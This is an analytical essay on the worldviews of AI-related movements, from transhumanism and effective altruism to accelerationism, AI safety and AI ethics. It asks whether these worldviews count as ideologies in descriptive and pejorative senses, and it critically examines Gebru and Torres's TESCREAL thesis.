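# Analysing the Worldviews of AI Movements as Ideologies

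## The movements and what they believe

Several movements have formed around the expectation that technology, especially artificial intelligence (AI), will radically change the human condition. Some of their members want to speed up that change, others want to slow or forbid it, and a few would be content to see machines replace humanity. For decades they were small circles that met on mailing lists, on blogs and in philosophy seminars. Today their members found and staff AI companies, advise governments and fund election campaigns. Sociologists, historians and critics have therefore begun to analyse their beliefs as ideologies, which are roughly shared systems of ideas about how the world is and what people should do in it.

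Three terms come up constantly. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that can learn and carry out almost any intellectual task a human can. Superintelligence is a system that outdoes people in virtually every kind of thinking and may set its own goals. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential, for instance through an unending worldwide tyranny.

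### The older futurist movements

Transhumanists believe that people should develop and use technology to enhance the human body and mind. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, the writer Ozy Brennan gives the examples of indefinitely long lives, new senses such as echolocation, and mathematical talent to rival John von Neumann's. The biologist Julian Huxley popularised the word "transhumanism" in a 1957 essay. The organised movement came later, largely from California, where the philosopher Max More co-founded the magazine *Extropy* in 1988. His version, extropianism, has the larger aim of humanity settling outer space and creating, or becoming, many kinds of "posthuman" mind. Extropians asked people to take life extension seriously and to resist limits on research.

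Singularitarians expect humans to create a superhuman intelligence in the medium-term future. The "singularity" is the point at which technology changes so fast that it permanently transforms human life. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, predicted in a 1993 essay that the means to create such an intelligence would exist within thirty years. The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularised the idea in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). Singularitarians ask people to prepare for the singularity, and some of them work to bring it about.

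Modern cosmism takes its name from Russian thinkers of the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries who hoped that science would defeat death and carry humanity into space. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel revived the name in *A Cosmist Manifesto* (2010), which urges people to merge with their machines and spread through the universe. Brennan treats cosmism as a near-synonym for extropianism, which is accurate enough for most purposes. The philosopher Émile Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru group these four movements and the next three under the acronym TESCREAL.

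### Rationalists, effective altruists and longtermists

The rationalist community formed around Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer on AI who founded the blog LessWrong in 2009, according to Xataka's *Racionalistas, altruistas eficaces y aceleracionistas*. Its central claim is that thinking well is a skill people can learn. Members study common errors in human judgement, try to hold beliefs as probabilities and revise them as evidence comes in. These practices don't necessarily lead to a concern with AI, but Yudkowsky had been warning about superintelligence since the 2000s, and the community came to share his argument. He argued that a superintelligent machine with goals unlike ours could destroy people because they were in its way, even if it didn't hate them.

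Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good. It started from an argument made in 1972 by the Australian philosopher Peter Singer, that anyone who would ruin their clothes to save a drowning child should also make sacrifices to save lives in distant countries, because distance makes no moral difference. The Standard's *Effective Altruism* traces the movement from this argument to 2007, when Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld left jobs in finance to start GiveWell, which analyses how much good charities do. Two years later, the Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord launched Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income. Others chose their careers to do the most good, and some took highly paid jobs in order to give most of the money away. In *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo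 eficaz*, Singer cites GiveWell's figures of more than $2.6 billion for the charities it recommends and an estimated 340,000 lives that this money will save.

Longtermism, which came out of the same Oxford circle in the 2010s, is the view that effects on the far future are among the most important considerations in ethics. Many adherents go further, as Vox's *How effective altruism went from a niche movement to a billion-dollar force* described in 2022, the year MacAskill published *What We Owe the Future*. They argue that because far more people could live in the future than live now, the most important thing an altruist can do is make sure that the future happens and goes well. In practice, that means working against existential risks such as engineered pandemics, nuclear war and AI. The two views are easy to confuse, and a good deal of the criticism of longtermism applies only to the stronger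 one.

### The AI safety movement

Members of the AI safety movement make the narrower claim that companies may soon build systems more capable than people without knowing how to make those systems act in line with human intentions and values. Researchers call this the alignment problem. The worry doesn't depend on concern for trillions of future people. Brennan points out that those who fear advanced AI generally expect it well before 2100, so many people now alive would be among the victims. Members of this movement need not be interested in longtermism or transhumanism.

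Its members disagree widely about what to do. Some concluded that people who understood the danger should build the technology themselves, and effective altruists helped start both OpenAI and Anthropic for that reason. According to *Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea*, a leader from *The Economist* in Hindustan Times, the extra competition probably sped up AI. Others do technical research or press for regulation. In July 2026, about 1,300 employees of American AI companies signed an open letter asking the government to slow automated AI development, according to The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, which attacks the signatories' allies.

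Yudkowsky wants much more than a slowdown. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques, it will kill everyone on Earth. The Decoder's *If anyone builds it, everyone dies* notes that Yudkowsky has gone as far as proposing military strikes on rogue data centres. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would limit the scale of AI training and restrict certain kinds of research.

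### Accelerationists and successionists

Adherents of effective accelerationism, or e/acc, want AI and other technology developed as fast as possible, with few restraints. The movement began partly as a parody of effective altruism. According to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, a Twitter user under the pseudonym Beff Jezos announced it in May 2022. The next year, Forbes identified him as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked at Google.

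In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022) argue that matter tends to arrange itself to capture more free energy and turn it into entropy. Life is one such arrangement. Intelligence helps living things find resources faster, and capitalism does the same for a civilisation by moving resources to whoever uses them well. In their view, regulators understand far too little of so complex a system to steer it, and trying to do so suppresses the variety that adaptation depends on. Jezos and bayeslord conclude that people should leave new technology to the market and help the whole process along. This last step is weak because an outcome that physics favours need not be good. A reader made this point in a comment by imagining a doctor who declines to treat a cancer patient because her body will nourish the soil.

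Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave accelerationism a much larger audience and a plainer argument. *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023) argues that everything good comes from growth, that technology is the only lasting source of growth, and that any slowing of AI will lead to deaths. Andreessen calls deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder". His list of "patron saints" includes Beff Jezos, Kurzweil and Nick Land, the philosopher whose earlier accelerationism inspired e/acc. But Andreessen differs greatly from the movement's founders in insisting that machines work for people and that people will remain their masters. Beff Jezos and bayeslord profess no particular allegiance to biological life and expect intelligence to leave it behind as it spreads into space.

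A closely related view is AI successionism, which holds that it would be acceptable or good for AI to replace humanity. The roboticist Hans Moravec presented an early version in *Mind Children* (1988), where he described intelligent machines as humanity's offspring and heirs. Successionism is hardly a movement yet, and its adherents need to do little except not insist on human control. It is hard to tell how many people hold the view. In June 2026, the journalist Jasmine Sun, who conducts long off-the-record interviews with AI researchers, described on the podcast of the careers charity 80,000 Hours a man at a workshop who feared that "the monkeys", meaning humans, would still be in charge after AGI. Sun has heard similar things from other influential people and calls such views "successionist-lite", but she doesn't think that most people in AI companies share them. Because her sources are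 anonymous, nobody else can check her account.

### Two opposing outlooks

The AI ethics and justice movement focuses on the harm AI does now and who suffers it. It took shape in American universities and technology companies in the later 2010s. In a well-known early study from 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that commercial programs for classifying faces by gender made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men. The movement has since taken up surveillance, copyright and labour. O'Neill and colleagues, who come to AI from ecological economics, describe its standard complaint that AI companies depend on insecure data work in the Global South while firms in the Global North keep the value. Members ask for audits and legal protection of workers and the public, and they sometimes ask a company not to build a system at all. Many have little patience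 with effective altruists or accelerationists. Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* is typical in treating both philosophies as a thin veneer over the technology industry's old impulses.

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. They argue that AI may well transform society, but over decades, because people and institutions adopt inventions slowly. They expect humans to stay in control and ask governments to make society more resilient to accidents and misuse instead of restricting who may build powerful models.

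### Who sides with whom

Rationalists and effective altruists share many members and ideas. Xataka describes a division of labour in which rationalists identify the problems and effective altruists provide the money and staff to address them. Accelerationists define themselves against both.

Yudkowsky and Andreessen are the clearest pair of opponents. Yudkowsky wants AI research to stop indefinitely because he believes it will kill everyone, while Andreessen thinks AI may be the best thing humans have ever invented and that delaying it will cause deaths. Yet Brennan observes that they share many beliefs. Both think that human minds are not unique, that the future will become very strange very soon, that AI will do much to shape it, and that intelligences descended from humanity should spread across the stars. Their dispute will seem odd to someone who shares none of these beliefs. Narayanan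 and Kapoor deny that the future will become so strange soon, and AI ethics researchers often suspect that talk of such a future draws attention away from present wrongs. Andreessen's list of enemy ideas includes both "existential risk" and "tech ethics".

### The movements in 2026

Accelerationists have influence with the American government. Spider's Web's *Nie rządzi żadną firmą, słucha się go Trump* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that White House officials and Republican advisers in Congress call Andreessen Horowitz before acting on AI. A former official told Bloomberg that the firm's chief lobbyist has a veto in practice, which the White House denies. The firm and its two founders have also given more than $115 million in the current election cycle, more than any other openly declared donor. Supporters of AI regulation have funding too, but less of it. Xataka reports that a fund backed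 by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman raised at least $75 million to oppose regulation, while Anthropic gave $20 million to the pro-regulation side. The administration is also hostile to effective altruists. *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA* (Yáñez-Richards, 2026) reports a September White House memo that attacks their movement as globalist and sectarian.

Effective altruism's most famous donor, Sam Bankman-Fried, went to prison for fraud after his cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022. Matt Reardon, a former adviser at 80,000 Hours, argues that the collapse sped up two changes already under way: the movement was becoming more professional, and its leading members were coming to agree that AI mattered more than any other cause. Many who once called themselves effective altruists now say only that they work on AI safety. MacAskill (2025), in *Effective altruism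 in the age of AGI*, reports that some colleagues regard effective altruism as a "legacy movement" and that AI safety groups are often displacing its groups on university campuses. He wants the movement to take on the whole transition to a world with AGI, including the concentration of power and the welfare of AI systems, while continuing its work on global health and animals.

Effective altruism has drifted toward AI in people, attention and prestige, but its funding has not followed to the same extent. When a member outside AI complained under Reardon's essay that funds for other causes had dried up, another replied that Coefficient Giving, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, had added $175 million to the $100 million it already planned to give through GiveWell for 2026. The first member conceded having overstated the point, but still felt that conferences and conversations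 had less and less to offer anyone who works on something else. Zachary Robinson, head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, says in Khaleej Times' *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) that AI safety gets the most emphasis, but that global health and development has for years received much more money. It would be a mistake to treat effective altruists and people who fear AI as the same group.

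Most of the public belongs to none of these camps. Sun describes a growing opposition of trade unions, social conservatives and environmentalists, who are motivated far more by distrust of corporate power than by any theory of superintelligence. But the people who build AI, fund it and write its rules often come from these movements or define themselves against them, which is why the movements' beliefs have attracted so much analysis. The questions are whether these outlooks, Gebru's and Andreessen's as much as Yudkowsky's, are ideologies, whether any of them is dangerous, and whether either would be a reason to think that what their adherents say about AI is false.

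## What it means to call a set of beliefs an ideology

The word "ideology" was originally the name of a science. *Theories of Ideology* (Buchanan and Levinson, 2025) traces it to the French aristocrat Antoine Destutt de Tracy, who wanted to study the material conditions that give rise to ideas. Karl Marx and Friedrich Engels later used it for the illusions they believed kept unjust societies going. By the 1990s, the word had so many meanings that the critic Terry Eagleton opened a book on the subject with a list of sixteen definitions, as Michael Morris recounts in *Knowledge and Ideology*.

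Two meanings of "ideology" matter most for the dispute over AI movements. In the descriptive sense, an ideology is a shared, distinctive system of factual and moral ideas that shapes how a group understands and acts in politics. The word implies no fault. In the pejorative sense, an ideology is a shared set of beliefs that misrepresents society and so helps sustain injustice. This is a serious accusation and requires much more evidence. A writer can easily show that longtermists have an ideology in the descriptive sense and leave readers believing that they have one in the pejorative sense.

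### The descriptive sense

In *Rethinking the Role of Ideology in Mass Atrocities*, the political scientist Jonathan Leader Maynard (2014) defines an ideology as a distinctive system of ideas, usually shared by a group or society, that underlies its members' understanding of politics and shapes their political behaviour. These ideas may be moral principles, factual claims, or "semantic" ideas about what a word or an event stands for. Leader Maynard thinks that scholars of mass killing focus too much on hateful values and too little on factual claims and meanings. Someone who believes that the victims are dangerous and that society is in crisis may think killing is permissible without feeling much hatred. Factual claims also matter in ordinary politics. The forecast that AGI will arrive within five years is a factual claim, but people who accept it will probably want different laws from people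 who expect AI to spread as slowly as electricity did.

Leader Maynard calls his criteria "scalar rather than binary". Ideas are more ideological the more distinctive and systematic they are, but even mundane, disorganised ideas are never entirely un-ideological. A voter's vague feeling that computers have gone too far is only slightly ideological, while a whole technology policy derived from thermodynamics is highly ideological.

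Leader Maynard defends this broad definition against the possible objection that it covers everything and is therefore useless. He points out that "culture" and "psychology" are broader still, and that social scientists use both without difficulty. Under his definition, calling a set of beliefs an ideology does not imply that it is false, oppressive or fanatical, which he wants scholars to determine through research. The broad definition also stops people from exempting ambitions just because they are familiar. Leader Maynard's example is the pursuit of national wealth, which seems unideological beside a plan to redistribute property. By the same reasoning, an official who wants American companies to win an AI race has ideological commitments, just as a protester who wants to stop the race does.

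A theory explains or predicts something. It differs from an ideology because one person can hold it alone, without wanting anything to change. Yudkowsky's argument that a superintelligence with alien goals would destroy humanity is a theory about machines. It becomes part of an ideology when a group combines it with moral claims and a shared vocabulary, and campaigns for a treaty. The same text can serve both purposes. Freeden (2018), in *Political Philosophy and Ideology*, remarks that the same passages of John Rawls, the American theorist of justice, can be read as inventive philosophy or as the ideology of a tiny tribe of East Coast academics.

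A worldview is harder to distinguish from an ideology. Ostrowski, who has written an introduction to the study of ideology, holds that the word essentially means a worldview. But a worldview can include beliefs about death or consciousness that have no bearing on politics. A transhumanist's belief that a mind could run on a computer is part of a worldview, whereas the demand that governments let people try it is part of an ideology.

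The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos described a research programme as a hard core of assumptions surrounded by hypotheses that researchers adjust when predictions fail. Some ideologies have much the same structure, but they differ from research programmes in their members' aims and in what counts as failure. Researchers ought to give up a programme that stops yielding discoveries, while an ideology can keep its adherents for as long as it helps them decide what to do. Technical work on alignment is a research programme, and an accelerationist can contribute to it without joining the AI safety movement.

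### Freeden's scheme, applied to longtermism

Michael Freeden, a political theorist at Oxford, treats an ideology as a cluster of concepts. The ideology would be unrecognisable without its core concepts. Adjacent concepts fill out the core and narrow its meaning, and peripheral ones connect the ideology to particular events and policies. The core of liberalism includes liberty, rationality, individuality, progress, sociability and the general interest, according to Norton (2021), *Two answers to the question ‘What is liberalism?’*.

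Concepts take much of their meaning from the concepts around them, as Times Higher Education's *Rooms with shifting views* (1998) explains in a review of Freeden's main book. Freeden uses the metaphor of a furnished room, in which the arrangement of the pieces matters as much as the pieces. For example, liberty suggests people developing their talents when it is placed beside individuality, but something quite different beside unlimited property. Freeden calls fixing one meaning of a disputable concept "decontestation". He says philosophers do this too, and compete with ideologists to control political language. Unlike philosophers, ideologists also compete to shape public policy.

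Longtermism has three plausible core concepts: impartial concern for people whenever they live, a vast possible future, and the power of people now alive to change that future for good. The ideology depends on all three. Without a vast future, longtermists would have no reason to rank the future above present needs. Without the power to change it, they could only regret that so many people are beyond anyone's help. Without impartiality, the view could shrink to a family's or a nation's care for its own descendants.

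The most important adjacent concepts are existential risk, humanity's potential and expected value, which is the value of an outcome multiplied by its probability. They considerably narrow the meaning of the core concepts. Changing the future for good could mean preserving a language or paying off a national debt, but when combined with the concept of existential risk, it mostly means preventing catastrophe. Expected value turns impartial concern into an amount that one can add up, so a small chance of saving trillions of lives may outweigh the certainty of saving thousands. Adherents of the stronger form of longtermism move existential risk close to the core, while those who hold only the weaker form can leave it further from the core.

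Longtermists also decontest equality. A socialist may understand it as a fairer division of wealth and power among the living, whereas a longtermist chiefly takes it to mean that a person's welfare counts equally whatever century they are born in. The two meanings are compatible, but a movement that thinks mainly in longtermist terms will direct its money and attention differently from one that thinks mainly in socialist terms.

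AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war began at the periphery of longtermism, as examples of things that could go wrong. According to Freeden, an ideology's core determines which events enter its periphery and how people interpret them, and those events in turn change the core. Longtermists, for instance, have less reason to dwell on mass unemployment than on a small chance of extinction, because a society can recover from unemployment. As AI advanced, it became the main concern of many longtermists, and it is now the core of another ideology, that of the AI safety movement.

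Effective accelerationists and longtermists share some concepts, including intelligence, growth and the spread of life through space. But effective accelerationists associate progress with the market and natural selection and conclude that nobody should steer it, whereas longtermists associate it with existential risk and conclude that someone must steer it.

The accuracy of this map depends on which texts the analyst chooses. Norton compares two books on liberalism that both use Freeden's method but give readers very different impressions of contemporary liberal thought. Freeden warns against relying on the best minds. In *Ideology* (2023), he says that John Stuart Mill was largely unrepresentative of nineteenth-century liberals, and he faults Marx and Engels for writing in the name of the workers while rarely examining what workers thought. An account of longtermism drawn from MacAskill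 and a few other philosophers could similarly misrepresent what most longtermists believe.

Freeden also argues that ideologies are breaking up, as people now pass them on in short messages, change them quickly and borrow pieces of them across old boundaries. Effective accelerationism, which its founder announced in a tweet, fits this description well. A follower can add "e/acc" to a username without having any opinion about the founders' claims about entropy, so it is risky to infer what followers believe from what the founders wrote.

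### The pejorative sense

Buchanan and Levinson quote a definition from the philosopher Tommie Shelby, who developed his account of ideology in work on racism. For Shelby, an ideology is a widely held set of loosely connected beliefs and implicit judgements that misrepresent significant social realities and, through this distortion, function to bring about or perpetuate unjust social relations. The distortion must itself contribute to the injustice, so it isn't enough for a group to hold some false beliefs and separately benefit from an injustice.

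Sexism is the standard example of an ideology. People who believe that women are naturally unsuited to demanding work will give them less of it. Women then have less chance to show what they can do, which makes the false belief look true and so keeps the injustice going.

Either condition can hold without the other. Someone who thinks a chatbot has a sense of smell is wrong, but nobody is oppressed as a result. Morris gives an example of the reverse, in which the authorities design a prison or a factory so that large groups cannot gather. This use of power may be unjust, but Morris doesn't count it as ideological control because it requires no deception. It works even if everyone understands the purpose of the design. AI companies have some power of this kind. A firm that owns the computers other people need can set its terms whether or not those people accept its founder's ideas.

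The philosopher Sally Haslanger objects that definitions like Shelby's focus too much on beliefs. Growing up in a society also gives people a language, a set of concepts and a habit of noticing some things and missing others. Her objection has some force for AI, since two people may agree on every fact about a model and still see it differently because one has learned to ask whether it is "aligned" and the other to ask who owns it. Buchanan and Levinson reply on behalf of Shelby's approach that such habits may depend on beliefs, so changing the beliefs can change the habits. This reply is enough to defend the definition, but a critic should still examine a movement's vocabulary as well as its stated doctrines.

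The injustice condition is the more troublesome of the two. Buchanan and Levinson complain that critics of ideology rarely say which theory of justice they rely on, although people disagree deeply about what justice requires. A socialist and a libertarian could agree about what Andreessen gets wrong and still disagree about whether his errors sustain an injustice.

### Three kinds of criticism

Buchanan and Levinson set out three ways to criticise an ideology, which the philosopher Raymond Geuss distinguished. In an epistemic critique, the fault lies in how people form, spread and accept the beliefs. In a functional critique, it lies in what the beliefs do, especially how they support an unjust order. A genetic critique is based on where the beliefs come from, and its proponents hold that properly understanding this origin gives people conclusive reason to reject them.

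The Stanford Review's accusation that effective altruists coordinated the case for slowing AI can serve as an example of epistemic critique. When many people call for a slowdown, their agreement is good evidence of a problem if they reached their conclusions separately. If they all got their view from the same few people, the public is counting one opinion many times. To establish this, a critic would have to show that the signatories of an open letter had no independent grounds for their opinion. Evidence that they knew each other or had the same funders wouldn't be enough, since people who already agree tend to find each other.

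The Current Affairs interview with Torres, *Why Effective Altruism and “Longtermism” Are Toxic Ideologies* (2023), offers a functional critique. Torres discusses why plutocrats like philosophies that favour voluntary charity over a redistribution of political power. The full argument would be that such a philosophy protects billionaires' position by letting them see themselves as benefactors of all humanity and persuading others to see them the same way. A critic must show not only that billionaires like the philosophy but also that it has this effect, which is harder. Some functional critics go further and say that the beliefs exist because of the effect, which needs a separate argument and has drawn separate objections.

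As Morris says, the source of a belief can never establish that it is false, though it can show that people are less justified in holding it than they suppose. Breland (2024), in *Merchants of Death*, supplies material for this kind of genetic critique by tracing effective accelerationism to Nick Land, a philosopher with far-right views. This origin alone does not show that the doctrine deserves rejection, because a person can accept Land's idea that technology and capitalism speed each other up without accepting his politics.

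Morris also points out that epistemic and functional critics work very differently. A functional critic sets aside whether beliefs are true and studies who holds them, how they spread and whom they benefit. Such a study of the AI safety movement would not show whether AI is dangerous.

### The critic's own position

Anyone who makes one of these criticisms can be accused of having an ideology too. Karl Mannheim, a sociologist in Germany between the wars, made this problem central to his book *Ideology and Utopia*. He disliked how politicians called their opponents ideologues but exempted themselves, according to Social Theory Applied's *Knowledge and the question of objectivity on Karl Mannheim* (2019). The book provoked more than thirty major papers in reply.

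Mannheim distinguished two conceptions of ideology. Under the particular conception, a person suspects that a specific statement by an opponent is a deception that serves an interest. An example is the accusation that an AI executive warns about superintelligence only to make the product sound powerful. The parties to such a dispute still share what Mannheim called "common criteria of validity" (quoted in the study notes *Karl Mannheim*) and can appeal to facts, such as whether the executive gave the same warnings in private or before there was anything to sell.

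Under the total conception, a person questions an opponent's whole worldview, including its concepts, and explains it by the social position of the opponent's group. For example, someone might claim that programmers imagine every mind as a machine for maximising some quantity because they spend their days writing programs that do this. Facts can't easily settle this dispute, because the accuser can explain the programmers' reading of the facts in the same way.

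A professor who explains engineers' beliefs by their social position also has a social position, with a salary and colleagues whose opinion matters. If social position shapes all thought, it shapes the professor's too. Mannheim accepted this and applied the total conception of ideology to everyone, including himself. Max Horkheimer, later the leading figure of the Frankfurt School of critical theorists, attacked him for it in *A New Concept of Ideology?* (1930). Margin Notes' *On the Falsity of Prevailing Ideas* summarises two of his objections. The first is that if every pattern of thought is ideological, the word loses its force as a criticism. The second is that the thesis that all thought depends on social position appears to exempt itself, since Mannheim presents it as true of everyone.

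According to CTWG's *Précis of Mannheim's Ideology and Utopia*, Mannheim's reply was that investigators could reach a kind of objectivity by making explicit the unconscious biases behind their work. This is good advice, and writers on AI could follow it more often by saying who pays them and which camp their friends belong to. But it only helps with the biases that investigators discover, and the most damaging ones are likely to be those they haven't noticed.

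Buchanan and Levinson divide the problem into three parts. Critics must explain why they can see through an ideology when the public can't, how they know their own claims are free of distortion, and how they can identify objective truths if ideology has affected the standards they use to judge objectivity. The philosopher Robin Celikates argues that critics need no special vantage point, because they can use the same ways of giving and checking reasons as everyone else, only more rigorously and with better information. Buchanan and Levinson object that the ordinary ways of checking may themselves be distorted, for instance if people routinely disbelieve women, and that even perfect reasoning goes wrong when it starts from distorted facts.

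Their objection is right in general, but Celikates's reply still holds in many cases. For example, anyone can check whether a face-classification program makes more mistakes with darker-skinned women, and the answer doesn't depend on a theory of society. The reply fails where the two sides dispute the standards, as when one treats a probability of extinction as serious evidence and the other thinks it is made up.

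Buchanan and Levinson place more hope in history. The first British abolitionists recognised that slavery was wrong in a society full of racist ideology, so it must sometimes be possible to escape an ideology. Buchanan's earlier work on such "moral pioneers" suggests that they could do without their old associates, had enough influence to make others listen, and had strong moral identities that moved them to act on what they had realised. Buchanan and Levinson propose studying more such cases, and they concede that theorists don't yet have a convincing solution.

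The abolitionists show that escape is possible, but they are much less help in deciding who has escaped now. Historians know that the abolitionists were pioneers because they already know that slavery was wrong. MacAskill, Yudkowsky, Andreessen and Gebru all have influence, strong moral convictions and a circle that would stand by them. Any of the four could be taken for a moral pioneer, though they can't all be right.

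Social influences on critics and engineers don't make their conclusions false. A critic who counts funding, friendships or class against one movement's beliefs must, to be fair, count them against every movement's, including the critic's own.

### Four cases

Longtermism, effective accelerationism and the AI ethics movement are all ideologies in the descriptive sense, because each group has a recognisable system of factual and moral ideas and acts politically on it. The claim that the far future matters greatly is a theory in ethics, and a philosopher could defend it without joining a movement. Longtermism becomes ideological when people use that claim to set priorities and direct money. "AI as normal technology" is less ideological on Leader Maynard's scale. It is mainly a forecast with a policy proposal, set out by the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor, and those who find it persuasive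 have less in common than effective altruists do. Still, Narayanan and Kapoor combine factual claims with a preference for resilience over restriction, and their choice of the word "normal" has political consequences. Their outlook may seem unideological largely because it is familiar.

Shelby's pejorative definition, by contrast, covers only widely held beliefs, so on a strict reading it excludes all four. A critic can fairly answer that a belief held by a few thousand people deserves the same scrutiny if they include the people who build and fund AI. If the critic is right, the remaining conditions are distortion, injustice and a link between them.

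The philosopher Alice Crary argues against longtermism in *The toxic ideology of longtermism* (2023). She agrees with journalists who accuse the movement of indulging its donors' techno-utopian fantasies while ignoring where their wealth came from, but finds this criticism "desperately incomplete" because she thinks an uncritical attitude to existing political and economic institutions is built into the philosophy itself. If she is right, longtermists misrepresent society by treating things people could change as fixed, and the rich benefit. The charge fits a longtermist who thinks only about which projects to fund, but it applies less well to those who want governments to restrain AI companies, or to MacAskill's proposal that effective altruists address the concentration of power. Crary has identified a real tendency, but showing that longtermism's core ideas produce it would take more evidence.

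Effective accelerationism comes closer to meeting the distortion condition. Marxists have long held that capitalist ideology makes a particular social order look natural or inevitable. Beff Jezos and bayeslord come close to doing this openly when they present markets as a continuation of physics, even though laws and governments made those markets and can change them. The injustice condition is harder to settle. Whether someone thinks the distortion sustains an injustice will depend on whether they expect lightly regulated AI to enrich a few firms at everyone else's expense or to make everyone richer and healthier.

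Many critical theorists would not call the AI ethics movement an ideology, because they define ideologies as supports of the existing order and this movement opposes it. Buchanan and Levinson reject that restriction, pointing out that social scientists often give revolutionary ideologies a central part in explaining the French and Russian Revolutions. So the same criteria should apply to the AI ethics movement. Its best-known findings, such as the unequal error rates of face classifiers, are accurate. Its most likely distortion is the suspicion that people talk about extinction to distract from present harms, which would misdescribe many people who are sincerely afraid. For this to count as ideology in Shelby's sense, the mistake would also have to sustain an injustice. It might do so by weakening support for laws that protect people from dangerous AI, but nobody has shown that it does.

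Narayanan and Kapoor could be badly wrong about the speed of AI without having an ideology in the pejorative sense, because a mistaken forecast about technology doesn't by itself misrepresent social relations. A better criticism would be that the word "normal" in "AI as Normal Technology" makes AI companies' present power seem natural. But the paper also calls for stronger public protection against accidents and misuse, which counts against that reading.

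### When the beliefs are true and also pay

A belief can be true and also benefit the people who hold it. Dentists, for example, earn their living from the belief that untreated cavities get worse. If AI could kill everyone, AI safety researchers would be right, and their belief would also bring them jobs, grants and influence. Investors in AI companies who believe that AI will cure most diseases could likewise be right and stand to profit.

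In the descriptive sense, a group can have an ideology whether or not its beliefs are true. On Shelby's definition, beliefs are ideological only if they sustain injustice through distortion, which excludes beliefs that don't misrepresent anything, however profitable they are. A purely functional critic, who sets truth aside, would have to call a true belief ideological if it helped to keep an unjust order going. People would then have to go on believing an ideology because it was correct. That is a good reason to prefer Shelby's definition when the word is meant as a criticism.

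Even so, people can be criticised for how they hold a true belief. Morris uses Shelby's distinction between illusion, a defect in what people believe, and false consciousness, a defect in how they hold it. An engineer with a large shareholding may be right that AGI will benefit humanity and still believe it mainly because of the shares. The engineer's response to contrary evidence would show whether the shares are the main reason.

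A group can also mislead people while saying only true things. For example, a company may truthfully report that its model helped discover a drug but not mention who will be able to afford it. Shelby's definition applies to a set of beliefs taken together, so a set of true beliefs can still misrepresent society if it leaves out enough other truths.

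## Treating several movements as one ideology

In the best-known attempt to analyse these movements as an ideology, Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres treat seven of them as one. They claim that transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism form a "bundle" that explains why companies are racing to build AGI. Torres, a former longtermist, coined the acronym TESCREAL while writing a paper with Gebru, partly to avoid repeating the seven names. The journal First Monday published the paper in 2024. By then Torres had explained the term to a wider public in Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, and Andreessen had for a while called himself a "TESCREAList" on Twitter.

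Some researchers accept the whole account. *Whose Safety?* (2026) relies on it to argue that the movement's idea of humanity leaves out Black people. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023), which sets out the disputes between AI ethics and AI alignment researchers, more cautiously describes the seven as "distinct but overlapping communities". The difference matters because a critic who sees the seven as one ideology will be tempted to use a quote from any one member against all the others.

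According to Jaiswal's (2025) summary, Gebru and Torres's *The TESCREAL Bundle* draws on the writings of leading figures in the push for AGI, investigative reporting about projects and money, and histories of eugenics and transhumanism. Intellectual historians often work this way, and it is a good way to find out who influenced whom but a poor way to find out what an ordinary member believes.

Their argument has five premises:

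1. Transhumanism descends from Anglo-American eugenics, and the other six movements are closely tied to transhumanism.
2. The same people and institutions appear in all seven.
3. Adherents share a vision of a posthuman utopia, and of an apocalypse that would prevent it.
4. The discriminatory attitudes of the old eugenicists persist among them.
5. Their ideas and money started the race to build AGI and keep it going.

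Gebru and Torres conclude that the bundle is a second wave of eugenics, and Torres adds that it is dangerous. But the premises are independent, so someone could accept that one small circle did much to start the AGI race and still reject all the claims about eugenics.

### From Galton to the extropians

Francis Galton coined the word "eugenics" in 1883. Eugenicists wanted people they judged superior to have more children and people they judged unfit to have fewer or none. They inspired laws under which American states sterilised tens of thousands of people. Gebru and Torres say this first wave declined in the 1970s and a second began in the 1990s, when genetic engineering made it possible in theory to "improve" people within a single generation.

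Julian Huxley is the direct link between eugenics and transhumanism. He was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962 and had given its Galton Lecture as early as 1936. In his 1957 essay on transhumanism, he wrote that the human species "can, if it wishes, transcend itself". Globaia's digest of the paper wrongly dates his development of transhumanism to his presidency, but the error hardly matters because he had supported eugenics for decades. His views on race fit this account less well, since he co-wrote *We Europeans* (1935), an attack on the race science of the time.

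There is much less evidence linking Huxley to the extropians. Max More co-founded *Extropy* 31 years after Huxley's essay. To show descent, a historian would want evidence that early extropians read Huxley, learned from his students or took over his organisation. A shared word is weak evidence of any of this, and the extropians had closer influences in libertarian economics, science fiction and cryonics, the practice of freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them. Torres's encyclopedia entry *TESCREAL* traces the movement to nineteenth-century Russian cosmism as well as to eugenics. If the movement has more than one ancestor, a critic needs a further reason to name the whole group after eugenics.

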